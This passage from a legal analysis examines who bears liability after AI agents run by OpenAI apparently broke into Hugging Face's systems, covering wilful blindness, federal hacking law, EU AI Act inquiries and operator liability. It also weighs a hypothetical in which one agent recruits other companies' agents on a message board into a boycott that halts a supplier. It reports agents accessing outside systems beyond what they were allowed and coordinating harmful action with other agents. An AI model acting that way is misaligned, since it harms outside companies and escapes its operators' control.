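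The word "knowingly" may be a greater obstacle. A law can bar the excuse that an AI acted on its own, but that doesn't prove that a person knew what the AI was doing. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST alleges employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness". LASST points to OpenAI's decisions to switch off safeguards and to give agents tasks that they couldn't solve as intended.

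The record offers some support for this. OpenAI staff had linked an alert to agents' use of a message board on 27 June and let the activity continue. But knowing that agents were misusing an internal server is different from knowing they would break into another company. American courts usually find wilful blindness only if the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. On the published evidence, it would be easier to prove that OpenAI was careless than that it was wilfully blind.

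State officials have taken separate action. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on 24 August to find out whether OpenAI's controls and oversight had violated the state's consumer protection laws, according to MLex (2026). LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported on 16 November that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had filed a lawsuit blaming the attack on a lack of safeguards. If Bonta relies on the Unfair Competition Law, he won't have to show that anyone lost money or property, so his case could reach the main questions even if LASST's fails.

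### Intent in federal hacking law

The central offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, require that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. One covers reckless damage, but only if the access itself was intentional. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised.

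Lawyers disagree about whether this could cover the attack on Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not consider such a charge under the current statute. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks that only the first company to suffer such an incident can plead ignorance. He argues that after a second, third or fourth incident, companies know what their agents can do.

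Kajunju's argument seems stronger for recklessness than for intention. A company may know that one agent in a thousand will break into something, but not know about any particular break-in. Prosecutors would have a better case against a company that discovered an attack in progress and let it continue. OpenAI identified the intrusion on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

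Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, points out that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and suggests that Congress may need to act. It could make reckless access a crime, or create a separate duty for companies that run agents. A general recklessness rule might also catch a security researcher whose scanning program strayed onto the wrong network. A rule written only for AI would avoid that problem, but Bailey doubts that amending the statute would help, because hacking laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. The Federal Trade Commission could also treat unauthorised hacks by agents as an unfair business practice, without having to prove the intent that criminal law requires.

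### The European Commission's inquiries

A regulator may not need to trace an attack to an instruction if the law already required the company to manage the risk. The EU's AI Act requires companies that build the most powerful models to assess and limit the dangers. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave the Commission's AI Office documents after their agents had hacked outside organisations. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Its first requests to leading developers asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

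Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission said it was still assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The companies' best defence may be that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. OpenAI can say it was running a laboratory test. The Commission could reply that the agents reached a real company's servers, although an accidental escape would be an unusual kind of real-world test. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

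The Commission might have a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol. That model ran only about 5% of the agents in the attack, but it was already public, so an exemption for work before release may not cover it. OpenAI could also object that the attack happened in July, before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, but the underlying duties had applied since August 2025.

### Should the operator pay whatever the instruction said?

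Some people would avoid much of this by making the operator liable in every case. The lawyer Ilia Kolochenko thinks existing law will work roughly this way. In The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, he says that a company that runs a security tool on somebody else's model will be fully liable if something goes wrong, and will rarely recover its money from the vendor because of disclaimers in the contract.

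Such a rule makes sense because the operator decides which tools and message boards an agent can use, and can keep logs and buy insurance. A victim usually can't see the instruction and shouldn't have to find it before being compensated. The law already treats some risky activities this way. For example, someone who keeps a tiger is liable if it injures a visitor, even if the cage was well built.

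Opponents can reply that most agents are not dangerous in the way tigers are. An operator that took every sensible precaution would pay as much as a reckless one, at least for the first accident. Customers who wrote dangerous instructions would have less reason to be careful if somebody else always paid. Operators might also cut their agents off from shared boards, which would prevent useful cooperation as well as boycotts. If the cause lies in training, the developer is better able to fix it.

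When agents have different operators, a rule that "the operator pays" doesn't settle which operator. The supplier would still need evidence of who influenced whom, though it would no longer need to prove what A's buyer had meant.

As a compromise, A's operator would have to pay the supplier first but could then recover the money from A's principal if the instruction had asked for the harm. That seems fairer than either extreme, and it would give operators a reason to keep instructions on file. It would make little difference in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI was the developer, the operator and the principal.

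### Claims over the stopped line

The company that runs the message board has a defence the others lack. In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what others post. In the EU, a host is generally not liable for illegal content it didn't know about, if it acts quickly once it finds out. All the defendants could also argue that the supplier was careless to let software stop its line without a human check.

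The table assumes that each buyer's company runs its own agent and that no people agreed to a boycott.

| Defendant | Strongest claim | Best defence | Record that would decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's principal | Negligence, for giving A a deadline and access to competitors' agents without any limits | The loss was purely financial, and nobody could have expected A to organise a boycott | The instruction, A's permissions, and any earlier warnings or test results |
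| B's principal | Breach of contract, if it had promised to order by that day | It had no duty to order | The purchase contract and the time of B's hold |
| Model developer | Product liability or negligence, for a model that recruits competitors when given an ordinary request | Lost profits aren't covered, and A's setup explains the post | Replays of A with other system prompts and other models |
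| Board's operator | Negligence, for ignoring warnings that agents were organising boycotts | It only hosted other people's posts | Complaints it received, and its log of which posts it delivered and removed |
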